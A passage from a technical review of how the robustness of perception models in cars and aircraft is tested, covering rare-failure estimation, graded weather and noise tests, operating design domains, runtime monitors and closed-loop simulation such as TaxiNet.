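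These errors make the model look safer than it is. They occur when the small random steps leave all the copies in one part of the region, so that they miss failures elsewhere. A repeat run with the same settings may produce the same wrong answer, so close agreement between runs is weak evidence of accuracy. Increasing the number of steps until the estimate stops rising is a better check, though not a conclusive one.

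### Faster versions of splitting

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, used a variant called the last-particle method, with as few as two samples. With two samples, they discard the one further from failing in each round and replace it with a copy of the other. They then move the copy about 40 times, rejecting any move that takes its score below that of the discarded sample. Each round roughly halves the estimated probability of failure.

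The method tests whether the failing share is below a critical value p instead of estimating the share exactly. Reaching a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ takes 46 rounds on average. If no failure has appeared after 64 rounds, the failing share is judged to be below 10⁻¹⁰ with 99% confidence. Those 64 rounds take about 2,600 runs of the model, compared with 46 billion for plain sampling at the same confidence. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas in plain sampling it grows with 1/p. But the 99% figure assumes that each replacement is as good as a new random draw.

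The researchers compared this test with a formal verifier on 225 questions about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using a critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰. The test passed all 107 cases that the verifier proved, but also nine that the verifier rejected. The researchers attribute these nine errors to too high a critical value. That is hard to believe for networks with five inputs, because a compact region containing 10⁻⁵⁰ of the possible inputs would measure only about 10⁻¹⁰ of the range in each direction, finer than ordinary single-precision numbers can represent. The failing regions could be extremely thin slivers, but the samples may instead have got stuck outside the failing regions, in which case a lower critical value would not help.

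The test took between about 1,000 and 1,500 runs per image on two large photograph classifiers, with uniform noise and a critical value of 10⁻¹⁵. ResNet50 passed on 81% of 100 images when each pixel could change by up to 0.02, and on 59% when the limit was 0.06. The smaller MobileNet passed on 71% and 50% at the same limits.

In their 2023 paper, Tit and colleagues used the model's gradient to steer the moves towards failures, as an attacker would, and corrected the estimate for the effect of this steering. On the digit classifier, this took ten moves per round, compared with 500 for the code of Webb and colleagues. The advantage was small on a simple test problem where the failing share was 10⁻⁶ and large on one where it was 10⁻¹². This version requires access to the model's internals, which a carmaker that buys a finished detector may not have.

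None of these methods reduces the number of images that testers need. Suppose they test 10,000 randomly chosen images and find a failing share below 10⁻¹⁵ for each. By the zero-failure rule, up to 3 in 10,000 images in use could still be fragile, and the model might fail on all of those. The bound on the overall failure probability would then be about 3 × 10⁻⁴, however small the failing shares for the tested images were. Splitting is therefore most useful when a few physical quantities, such as the positions and speeds of two aircraft, describe the entire input, because testers can then apply it to the whole range of situations at once.

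### RoMA, PROVEN and PRoA

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate how often rare failures occur by fitting a normal distribution to confidence scores, rather than searching for the failures directly. They draw 1,000 perturbations of an image and, for each, record the model's highest confidence score for any wrong class. They count a failure only if this score exceeds 60%, because they assume a safety-critical system would warn its operator when confidence is lower. If the scores are normally distributed, their mean and standard deviation determine the share above 60%. In one example, the mean was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059, so the threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and the estimated failure rate was about 4%.

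The scores followed a normal distribution for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images. For the rest, Levy and Katz applied the Box–Cox transformation, which raises each score to a power chosen to make the distribution more nearly normal. They then tested the transformed scores and gave no result for images whose scores still failed the normality test. This produced results for 82% to 90% of the images, depending on the experiment. The average failing share was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks, which suggests that engineers should set separate requirements for different classes, such as stop signs and parking signs.

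A normality test on 1,000 samples cannot reveal much about rarer events, although Levy and Katz regard it as a guarantee that the results are sound. If one perturbation in 10,000 triggers a separate kind of error, there is a 90% chance that none of the samples contains it. The curve would still appear to fit, but the estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude. The fit is better supported when around 1% of perturbations cause failures, but testers could then simply count the failures.

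Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate a bound without any sampling. They start from a verifier that bounds the lead of the correct class over a wrong class by a linear formula, with a weight Aᵢ for each pixel. Let μ be the value of this formula for the unperturbed image. In the worst case, every pixel changes by ε in the harmful direction, so the verifier can only prove the image safe if

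μ > ε · Σ |Aᵢ|.

Random changes partly cancel out. If they are independent, symmetric and no larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(failure) ≤ exp( −μ² / (2ε² · Σ Aᵢ²) ).

Weng and colleagues then looked for the largest ε at which the model stays correct with at least 99.99% probability. This ε was up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case limit for small digit classifiers, but only 1.6% to 15.8% larger for ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10. The formula for the probability would allow much larger gains if the weights stayed the same. The gains are probably modest because the linear formula has to hold for every perturbation within the limit and becomes less accurate as the limit grows.

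PROVEN's bound involves no sampling error, so it is certain if the method's assumptions hold. The main assumption is that pixels change independently, or that the noise is Gaussian with known correlations, whereas a passing cloud changes all the pixels together.

PRoA, a method by Tianle Zhang, Wenjie Ruan and Jonathan Fieldsend, deals with changes of this kind, including rotations, shifts and colour changes. Testers draw an angle or a colour change at random, apply it to the whole image and run the model. They repeat this until a confidence bound shows whether the failure rate is above or below their target. PRoA requires no assumptions about the model, but because it uses plain sampling, it needs a great many runs when the target is very low. Testers also have to decide how likely each angle is. A camera mounted on a car will rarely tilt by 30 degrees, so a test that treats all angles up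 to 30 degrees as equally likely may greatly overstate the failure rate.

### When the distribution is unknown

All of these methods require a distribution of perturbations, which in practice nobody knows exactly. Researchers mostly use uniform or Gaussian noise because it is convenient. The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that a precise estimate for the wrong noise may be of little use.

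Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, first released in November 2025, propose estimating the risk conservatively. Instead of choosing one distribution, testers choose a set of distributions and report the lowest probabilistic robustness that any of them produces:

PR_conservative(x) = minimum of PR(x, ω) over all distributions ω in the set

The conservative figure can't be higher than the probabilistic robustness under any single distribution in the set, or lower than worst-case robustness. If the set includes distributions that each produce only one perturbation, the conservative figure equals worst-case robustness, because one of them produces the most harmful perturbation.

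To search for the minimum, the researchers trained a small network to output a mixture of several Gaussian distributions. They drew low-resolution patterns from the mixture, enlarged them to the size of the image and kept them within the limit. Neighbouring pixels therefore change together, as they do in many real disturbances. For a ResNet18 classifier on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 16/255 per pixel, the results were:

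| Perturbation | Images that stay correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Most harmful distribution found | 76.3% |
| Simple three-step attack | 3.1% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% |

The choice of distribution matters, since the failing share is more than eight times as large under the most harmful distribution as under uniform noise. But 76.3% is not a guaranteed lower bound. The search got down to 73.3% with one distribution for all images, but only to 84.2% when it could adapt the distribution to each image. The minimum cannot be higher in the second case, because the search could still use the same distribution for every image. With a distribution that depended on the correct label, it reached 64.9%. The search evidently misses the minimum by a wide margin in some settings, so the true conservative figure may be lower than 76.3%.

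Testers still have to choose the set of distributions. A set limited to changes of 16/255 per pixel leaves out snow and dirt, and a set that includes every distribution only reproduces the worst case. Wang and colleagues suggest that the set could represent all the noise a sensor might produce. Engineers would need measurements from the sensor to define such a set, but they would not have to determine the exact distribution. The conservative figure is probably most useful for checking how much a test result depends on the choice of uniform noise.

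### Proving part and sampling the rest

Testers can save samples by proving that most inputs are safe and sampling only among the others. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, published in September, do this for ordinary programs. If a proof covers all inputs except a region that occurs with probability w, then

P(failure) = w · P(failure | input in the region).

In one example, a single proof shows that a safety monitor cannot fail when its input is below 50. Inputs of 50 or more occur in 0.57% of cases, so each sample from that region provides as much information as about 176 samples from the whole range. To show that a failure probability is below one in a billion, testers would need three billion samples without a proof. With a proof, the number depends on w, the proportion of cases the proof doesn't cover. They would need three million samples if w is one in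 a thousand, and 3,000 if w is one in a million.

Ray and Thakkar wrote a tool that decides at each step whether another proof or more samples would reduce the uncertainty faster. The number of samples is therefore not fixed in advance, as an ordinary 95% bound requires. Testers who keep checking such a bound and stop when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time, so the tool uses wider bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously.

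The tool determined the probability exactly for 59 of 126 programs from a software verification competition, compared with 51 for proofs alone and none for sampling alone. Its median margin of error was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for proofs alone. Sampling alone had the smallest median margin, 0.05 points, because the probability was close to zero in many of the programs. Combining the methods is therefore most useful when failures are rare and confined to a region that the prover can isolate.

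Ray and Thakkar tested only programs that work with whole numbers and assumed that the inputs are independent with known distributions. The same arithmetic would apply to a neural network with a few physical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, where verifiers can already prove properties for whole regions of the input space. It is much harder to apply to camera images, because engineers can neither describe which of all possible images a proof covers nor say how often real images fall outside that set.

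### Training against attacks and against noise

Developers can try to improve probabilistic robustness by training on randomly perturbed images, or worst-case robustness by training on attacked images. PRBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. In most cases, training on attacked images improved both kinds of robustness, and it improved probabilistic robustness more than training on randomly perturbed images did. Training on randomly perturbed images had almost no effect on worst-case robustness.

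These are the results for one network design on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. The last two columns, which are not in the benchmark, show accuracy without perturbation multiplied by probabilistic robustness. This approximates the share of all images that the model gets right under noise.

| Training | Correct without perturbation | Correct under AutoAttack | PR at 0.03 | PR at 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.12 |
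|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Attacks (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

PGD is the many-step version of the fast gradient method. In the hybrid method, developers run several PGD attacks on each training image and train on the result that lies in the largest region of failures. Each pass through the training data took 160 seconds, compared with 30 for ordinary attack training and 3 for training on noise.

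Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at probabilistic robustness. The last two columns cast some doubt on this. Probabilistic robustness leaves out images that the model gets wrong before any noise is added, and attack training makes those more common. With mild noise, the attack-trained model gets about 16% of all images wrong, more than twice as many as the noise-trained one. The attack-trained model does better only when the noise is strong, and even then its advantage varies. A model trained on Gaussian noise gets 79.6% of all images right under uniform noise at 0.12, about the same as the attack-trained model. Under Gaussian noise at 0.12, it gets 66% right and the attack-trained model gets 77%.

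For a camera that encounters mostly mild noise and no attackers, training on noise may be a better choice than adversarial training. The case for adversarial training is stronger if the noise could be severe or unfamiliar.

The benchmark also includes a method that trains on the most harmful of several random perturbations. The resulting model classified 33% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack but none under a different attack, so the PGD result overstated the model's worst-case robustness.

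### Rare random failures and attackers

The inequality from PROVEN helps explain why a model can withstand nearly all random noise and still fail under every determined attack. Take a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels and a model whose score depends equally on every pixel. Suppose the correct class would lose its lead if every pixel moved by half the permitted amount in the harmful direction. An attacker who knows that direction succeeds in one attempt. Independent random noise moves some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the opposite direction, so most of the effect cancels out. The inequality shows that the probability of such noise causing a misclassification is at most exp(−1250), or about 10⁻⁵⁴³.

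No amount of random testing would reveal this weakness. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also miss such failures, because such failures can occupy a region whose probability is below the chosen minimum or exactly zero.

A small share of failing perturbations slows down an attacker who only tries random noise. But an attacker who can see the model's scores can keep whichever perturbation comes closest to a failure and vary it, as splitting does. With two samples and 20 moves per round, the last-particle method would need about 55 rounds, or 1,100 runs of the model, to find a failure that only one random perturbation in a trillion would cause.

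## Graded tests that map the operating envelope

A graded test shows how a model's performance changes as conditions get worse, whereas random sampling estimates how often the model fails under one fixed distribution of perturbations. Testers raise one condition, such as noise, fog, darkness or viewing angle, in steps and measure the model's error at each step. They then set a limit on tolerable error and find where the model crosses it, which gives one edge of the operating envelope. Toxicologists find safe doses in much the same way, and engineers have borrowed their term "dose-response curve".

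### From a curve to a limit

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran such a test on Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters from NVIDIA, where both researchers work. The model takes camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and predicts the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points. The researchers added random noise with standard deviation σ, presumably on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, to every pixel in 1,996 clips of real driving. They describe σ = 10 as typical for a camera sensor and σ = 70 as severe. They measured error as the average distance between the predicted path and the path the car actually took.

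| Noise level σ | Mean path error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | |
| 10 | 2.01 m | 1.93 to 2.10 m |
| 30 | 2.07 m | 1.98 to 2.15 m |
| 50 | 2.16 m | 2.07 to 2.24 m |
| 70 | 2.30 m | 2.21 to 2.40 m |

If engineers tolerate a rise of 15%, the limit is 2.30 metres, which the curve reaches at about σ = 70. The confidence interval at that point extends well above and below the limit, so the edge of the envelope is uncertain.

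The researchers fitted a straight line to the results at four noise levels, with a slope of about 5 millimetres per unit of σ. They acknowledge that four points are little data for such a fit. Equal steps in noise added 0.06, 0.09 and then 0.14 metres, so the curve may well bend upwards, in which case a straight line would be too optimistic beyond σ = 70.

Other curves bend the opposite way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports a test of a drone detector at ten fog levels. The detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.545 in total, including 0.194 at the lightest level. Testers who drew a straight line between the scores in clear air and dense fog would have greatly overestimated the detector's performance in light fog.

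A single curve can also hide differences between types of object. According to *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the performance of detectors trained in clear daylight stayed fairly stable on cars in bad weather but fell much more on buses and trucks.

### Noise limits for each manoeuvre

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) asked in *When and How Severely* whether one noise limit suits all driving. They used the same clips under eight perturbations: the four noise levels, a darker and a brighter image, and light and heavy fog. For each manoeuvre, they looked for the highest noise level at which the mean error stayed less than 15% above its value on clean images.

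| Manoeuvre | Clips | Error on clean images | Highest σ within budget | 95% interval for σ | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
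| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |

The limit for all clips together was σ = 50. Four of the six manoeuvres were still within budget at σ = 70, the highest level tested, so their limits could be higher. The researchers conclude that a single limit is needlessly strict for these four. They suggest that traffic lights and crossing vehicles stand out enough to be recognised despite the noise, while lane keeping and following depend on finer details. A seventh manoeuvre, nudging to the right, stayed within budget only up to σ = 30, but the test included only seven clips of it.

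The last column covers the runs, about a third of the total, in which a perturbation changed the model's written explanation. The researchers sorted these runs into six bands by how far the predicted path had moved, and counted the two highest bands as severe. Stop-signal scenes tolerated more noise than lane-keeping scenes, but their share of severe errors was about four times as high. This is plausibly because a model that misjudges a stop signal drives on, whereas one that misjudges a lane edge drifts slightly. The researchers therefore want an operational design domain (ODD) to give a noise limit and a severity figure for each manoeuvre.

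The evidence for different noise limits is weak. On the clips with a classified manoeuvre, the overall error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres, 5 millimetres over the budget of 2.209 metres. The overall limit dropped to σ = 50 only because no level between 50 and 70 was tested. If the error grew as fast as it did in the full set of clips, it crossed the budget at about σ = 69 (this estimate is not in the paper). With more closely spaced noise levels, most of the gap between the overall limit and the four higher ones might disappear.

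To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers drew new sets of clips at random from the original ones 10,000 times and recalculated the limits. Stop-signal scenes stayed within budget at σ = 70 in only 56% of these sets, and intersections in 58%. All six intervals include both 50 and 70. Right turns look the most robust, at 97.5%, but there were only 40 right-turn clips, and their error fell as the noise increased, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

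A percentage budget also allows a larger rise in error for manoeuvres that start with a large error. The allowed rise is 0.37 metres in stop-signal scenes but only 0.20 metres in lane keeping. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the error in stop-signal scenes rose by up to 0.36 metres, one of the largest rises of any manoeuvre. If every manoeuvre had the same budget in metres, stop-signal scenes might have had one of the lowest limits.

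The difference in severity is better supported. The percentages correspond to about 71 severe errors in stop-signal scenes and 13 in lane keeping. These are about 2.9% and 0.8% of all runs in each scenario, including runs whose explanation did not change, so the ratio hardly changes. But the figures pool all eight perturbations, not just noise, and omit any severe errors in runs where the explanation stayed the same.

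The distances behind the bands are easy to misread because they are eight times the typical displacement of one point. The formula squares the displacement of each of the 64 points, adds the squares and takes the root. *Lost in Fog* reports that paths moved by more than 5 metres in 70.6% of clips at σ = 70, and describes this as enough to leave a lane by a wide margin at motorway speed. By the study's formula, however, 5 metres corresponds to a typical displacement of only about 0.6 metres. The typical displacement for the two severe bands is roughly 10 and 16 metres.

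Neither study measures collisions. The clips are recordings, so the model's output does not steer the car, and errors cannot build up. A predicted path can differ from the recorded one and still be safe, while a small deviation beside a cyclist can be fatal. The perturbations that the researchers call "attacks" are noise, lighting changes and fog, and nobody searched for the most harmful versions. The limits therefore don't show how the models would perform under deliberate attacks.

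### Several conditions at once

Testers have to vary conditions together, because testing fog and darkness separately does not show how a model performs on a foggy night. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulation in which detection of a stop sign partly hidden by a tree broke down when several kinds of extreme weather coincided. When conditions are varied together, the limit is a boundary across their combinations rather than a single value for one condition.

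Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, drew such maps for three vehicle detectors. They took 7,481 labelled street photographs and edited in fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from none to full. With up to three conditions at a time, and no mixture of rain and falling snow, this gave 4,201 settings. A detector passed a setting if its F1 score over all the photographs was at least 0.65, where

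F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false detections + missed vehicles).

| Detector | F1 in clear weather | F1 in half fog and lowest light | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 (72%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 (54%) |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 (12%) |

YOLO11s has the best score in clear weather and the largest envelope, but it is the only one of the three detectors to fail in half fog and the lowest light. Engineers cannot simply reuse one detector's map for another. When Li and colleagues tried this, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 1% with the detector's own map.

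The choice between a relative and a fixed limit also matters. In half fog and the lowest light, RT-DETR-L loses only 5% of its clear-weather score, while YOLO11s loses 18%. RT-DETR-L would easily pass in these conditions if the limit were a 15% loss, like the one for the driving model. A fixed requirement makes more sense for safety because the danger depends on how many vehicles a detector misses, not on how many more it misses than on a clear day.

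Three conditions at nine levels make 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 settings, and each test means running the detector on every photograph. To save tests, the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at untested settings from the results at nearby ones, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. After seven tests of YOLO11s, for example, the estimate for one mixture of fog and low light was 0.658, with a standard deviation of 0.078. The probability of passing was therefore

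Φ((0.658 − 0.65) / 0.078) ≈ 0.54,

where Φ is the same normal distribution function as in randomized smoothing. The program tests whichever setting should do most to settle the pass-or-fail decisions across the whole map. It chose this one, and the detector scored 0.643, a fail.

For maps with three conditions, the program stopped after 69 tests on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged at most 5% of failing settings and at most 5% of passing ones. In the other two runs, the detector failed at only six and thirteen settings respectively, and the program wrongly passed one of them each time. The method can easily miss small pockets of failure like these because it assumes that neighbouring settings give similar scores.

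The maps also depend on the scene. For a new photograph from a known route, the researchers correctly predicted 78% of the pass-or-fail results before running any tests on it, and 82% after four tests. Even then, they wrongly predicted a pass for 16% of the settings at which the detector failed. All the weather was synthetic, and they do not establish whether the boundaries hold in real weather on new routes.

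Such maps are hard to compare between studies because researchers define their levels differently. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes the severity scales in use as incompatible. On Priyadershi and Frtunikj's scale, heavy fog is level 0.7 and limits visibility to about 100 metres. By Li and colleagues' formula, visibility is already that low at level 0.5, if visibility means the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. An envelope in metres of visibility would be more useful than one in levels, and a car or a weather station could measure visibility.

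### Operating limits from adversarial inputs

Testers can also use adversarial attacks to find the limits of the operating envelope. In *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, a case study published by the UK government, the testing company Advai says it stress-tests a model with adversarial inputs, records where the model fails and sets operating limits accordingly. It looks for expected weaknesses, such as trouble with foggy or rotated images, and for small, unexpected changes that cause errors. Advai says that methods for finding these unexpected changes often reveal the expected weaknesses too.

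Advai says that its tests are not exhaustive, that they require experts and constant re-evaluation, and that the client has to decide which failures are acceptable. It also says that limits that are too strict may reduce a system's ability to adapt. The case study names no model and gives no figures, so it is evidence that Advai offers this service but not that the resulting limits are accurate.

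Limits found with attacks can be far stricter than ordinary operation requires. The toy sign detector's envelope under attack ends at 0.05. With independent random noise, however, the detector fails only about once in 3,000 tries, even if each pixel can take any brightness from 0 to 1. If engineers tolerate one failure in 1,000, the envelope for noise covers the whole brightness range.

### Deriving an ODD from data

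Engineers usually define the ODD from expert knowledge before they test. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) started from hazards instead. For a self-parking car, they traced the danger of hitting a pedestrian back to measurable conditions such as fog, lighting and speed. They then refined the boundaries using simulation results and a decision tree, a program that learns if-then rules from examples.

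An engineer needs to check the learned rules. For the same range of light and visibility, one published rule excludes all speeds above 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h unless it rains very heavily. Rules like these probably reflect gaps in the simulation data, not real limits of the car.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole ODD from recorded operation. Around each recorded situation, they place a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at that situation and falls towards 0 with distance. The affinity of a new situation x combines all these functions:

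α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · …

If two recorded situations each contribute 0.6, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The new situation belongs to the ODD if its affinity exceeds a threshold. The researchers can set this threshold using held-out recordings, for example so that it excludes 10% of them.

The method was tested on two simplified collision-avoidance systems whose true operational design domain (ODD) was known, with 622,110 recorded situations for climbs and descents and 385,925 for turns. Over 99% of the test situations the method accepted lay inside the true ODD. But it rejected 41% of the situations inside the true ODD for climbs and descents, and 54% for turns, mostly because no recorded flight had come near them.

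A simpler method is to draw the tightest convex shape around all the recordings, but it does worse when the ODD has a hole in it. In one test, the researchers removed the recordings from a region they wanted to exclude. The convex shape still accepted 55% of test situations from that region, compared with 4% for their own method.

An operational design domain (ODD) derived from data shows where a system has operated, whether or not it operated safely. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that such an ODD includes dangerous conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes safe ones that do not. Engineers still need graded tests to find out how well the model performs in both kinds of conditions.

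### Coverage of many conditions

Graded tests quickly become unmanageable as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions at five levels each give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations.

Ten conditions with five levels each give about 9.8 million combinations. Testing each combination once, at one test a minute, would take more than 18 years. To show by the zero-failure rule that the miss rate is below 1% in every combination, testers would need 300 trials without a failure in each, or 2.9 billion in total. An eleventh condition with five levels would multiply the number of trials and the testing time by five.

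Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to make the number manageable for the system that advises pilots to climb or descend. They divided its five inputs into bins:

- 100 bins for the difference in altitude
- 32 for the aircraft's own vertical speed
- 32 for the other aircraft's vertical speed
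- 60 for the seconds until the two are closest
- 9 for the previous advice

Multiplying the bin counts gives 55.3 million combinations. The researchers first reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice to one bin each, which left 192,000.

They then used physics to remove combinations that cannot lead to a collision. An aircraft climbing or descending at 3,200 feet per minute covers about 533 feet in ten seconds. A near-collision means coming within 100 feet vertically, so with ten seconds to go, an altitude difference of more than about 633 feet is harmless. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations.

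The existing data had 1.97 million rows but reached only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. The flights had not been planned for coverage, and most repeated similar situations. The method lists the missing combinations so engineers can simulate them next.

Stefani and colleagues' reduction probably drops some combinations that matter for safety, although they say it keeps them all. Most of the reduction comes from fixing two inputs, so the result applies only when the other aircraft flies level. Aircraft that are moving apart can also turn back towards each other, and bad advice might make them do so.

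A combination counts as covered once it has one data point. The researchers emphasise that full coverage would therefore show that testers had tried every combination, but not that the system had worked in each one.

Coverage also counts common and very rare combinations equally. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that test results for a learned component are meaningful only if the tests follow the operational profile. This is a problem for combinatorial testing, in which engineers reduce the number of tests by, for example, including every pair of levels at least once. A few dozen tests can cover all the pairs for ten conditions at five levels each, but the share of those tests that fail does not estimate the failure rate in operation.

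Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to a structured description of the operational design domain, using obstacle detection for automatic trains as an example. Engineers specify how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another, such as how temperature depends on the season. A program then calculates the joint probabilities and draws representative tests.

Representative tests include few rare combinations of conditions. If dense fog at night occurs in one hour in 10,000, a representative set of 10,000 tests will contain about one such case, and more than a third of such sets will contain none. Engineers therefore need tests that deliberately cover rare combinations to find weak spots, and data on how often those combinations occur to work out how much the weak spots matter.

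### Runtime monitors

An operating envelope protects people only if the system can detect when it has left the envelope. A runtime monitor checks each input or output during operation and rejects those it classifies as unreliable. The system can then slow down, switch to another sensor or alert a person.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a detector that finds the runway during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the ODD. The second compares properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checks for unusual signals inside the detector. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The last column of this table is calculated from the other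 two and is not in the paper.

| Monitor | Wrong and accepted (share of all images) | Right but rejected (share of all images) | Wrong among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal signals | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors halve the number of model errors that get through, mainly because they reject 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced these errors from 20.2% to 12.0% of all images, nearly as far. The monitors for position and image properties are hardly better than chance on these images. The monitor for internal signals is more selective, but it still lets through four-fifths of the errors.

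The monitor for image properties did much better on some deliberately degraded images, catching every error under random noise. But at the mildest noise level it rejected nearly every image, even though the detector was right on 68% of them. With medium frosted-glass blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors. A monitor therefore needs its own graded tests, because its error rates depend on both the kind and strength of the perturbation.

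Priyadershi and Frtunikj tried using a change in the driving model's explanation as an alarm. Across the eight perturbations, it caught 64.7% of the cases in which the path moved by more than 5 metres on their measure, and gave a false alarm in 10.2% of the others. At σ = 10 the false-alarm rate was 4.1%, but at σ = 70 it was 27.1%, and the alarm missed over a third of the large deviations. A car could not use this alarm as it stands because it needs a clean copy of each image for comparison. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next instead, but have not yet tested this.

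*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs looks at the effect on the learned component, not on the whole vehicle. The effect on the vehicle depends on how long the rejections last. An aircraft can easily do without one image if the next is accepted. But in the thickest simulated fog, Dario and colleagues' monitor for image properties rejected 95% of images, although the detector still found the runway in 71%. A pilot landing in such fog would lose the detector's help for most of the approach.

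## Simulation of the whole vehicle or system

Missing a stop sign in one image often does no harm, because the car may detect it in the next. But a car that misjudges the lane edge by a few centimetres in every image might drift off the road without ever making an error that testers would count as a failure. Engineers tell these cases apart with closed-loop tests, in which the model's outputs steer the vehicle and so change the images it receives next. Most of these tests take place in simulators, where testers can crash the vehicle many times without damage or injury.

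### How errors fade or build up

Suppose a lane-keeping model adds 10 centimetres of sideways error at every step, and a share a of the previous error remains:

new error = a × old error + 10 cm

If a is 0.8, the car corrects a fifth of its error at each step and settles half a metre from the centre of the lane. If a is 1.1, the error grows and reaches 5.7 metres after 20 steps. An open-loop test on recorded images would give an error of 10 centimetres for both cars, because every recorded image shows the road from the middle of the lane.

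Errors can grow in this way if a model performs worse once the vehicle is off course. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, found this pattern in TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet identified the aircraft's position correctly in 84% of images from the centreline, but in only 36% from the outer right of the taxiway and 25% from the outer left. It classified 38% of the outer-left images as being on the centreline, which leaves the controller with no position error to correct. The researchers suggest that the developers trained the network mainly on images from aircraft following the centreline.

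Attackers can exploit the same build-up. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied an attack on cars that share sensor data. The attacker falsified the position of a nearby vehicle by at most half a metre per frame, and the victim's tracking and prediction software turned these shifts into path errors averaging up to 10 metres. In closed-loop simulation, the victim braked needlessly in 75% of the scenarios in which a vehicle falsely appeared to move into its lane.

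### TaxiNet and its measured error probabilities

TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle of its heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted to know how likely the aircraft is to stray more than 8 metres from the centreline or turn more than 35 degrees away from it. They left the camera and the network out of the analysis and used the network's measured error probabilities instead, from 11,108 test images. For the heading, these were:

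| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined these probabilities with a simple controller and a coarse model of the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move from one state to another. A program can calculate the exact probability that such a chain reaches a forbidden state, without random sampling. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second.

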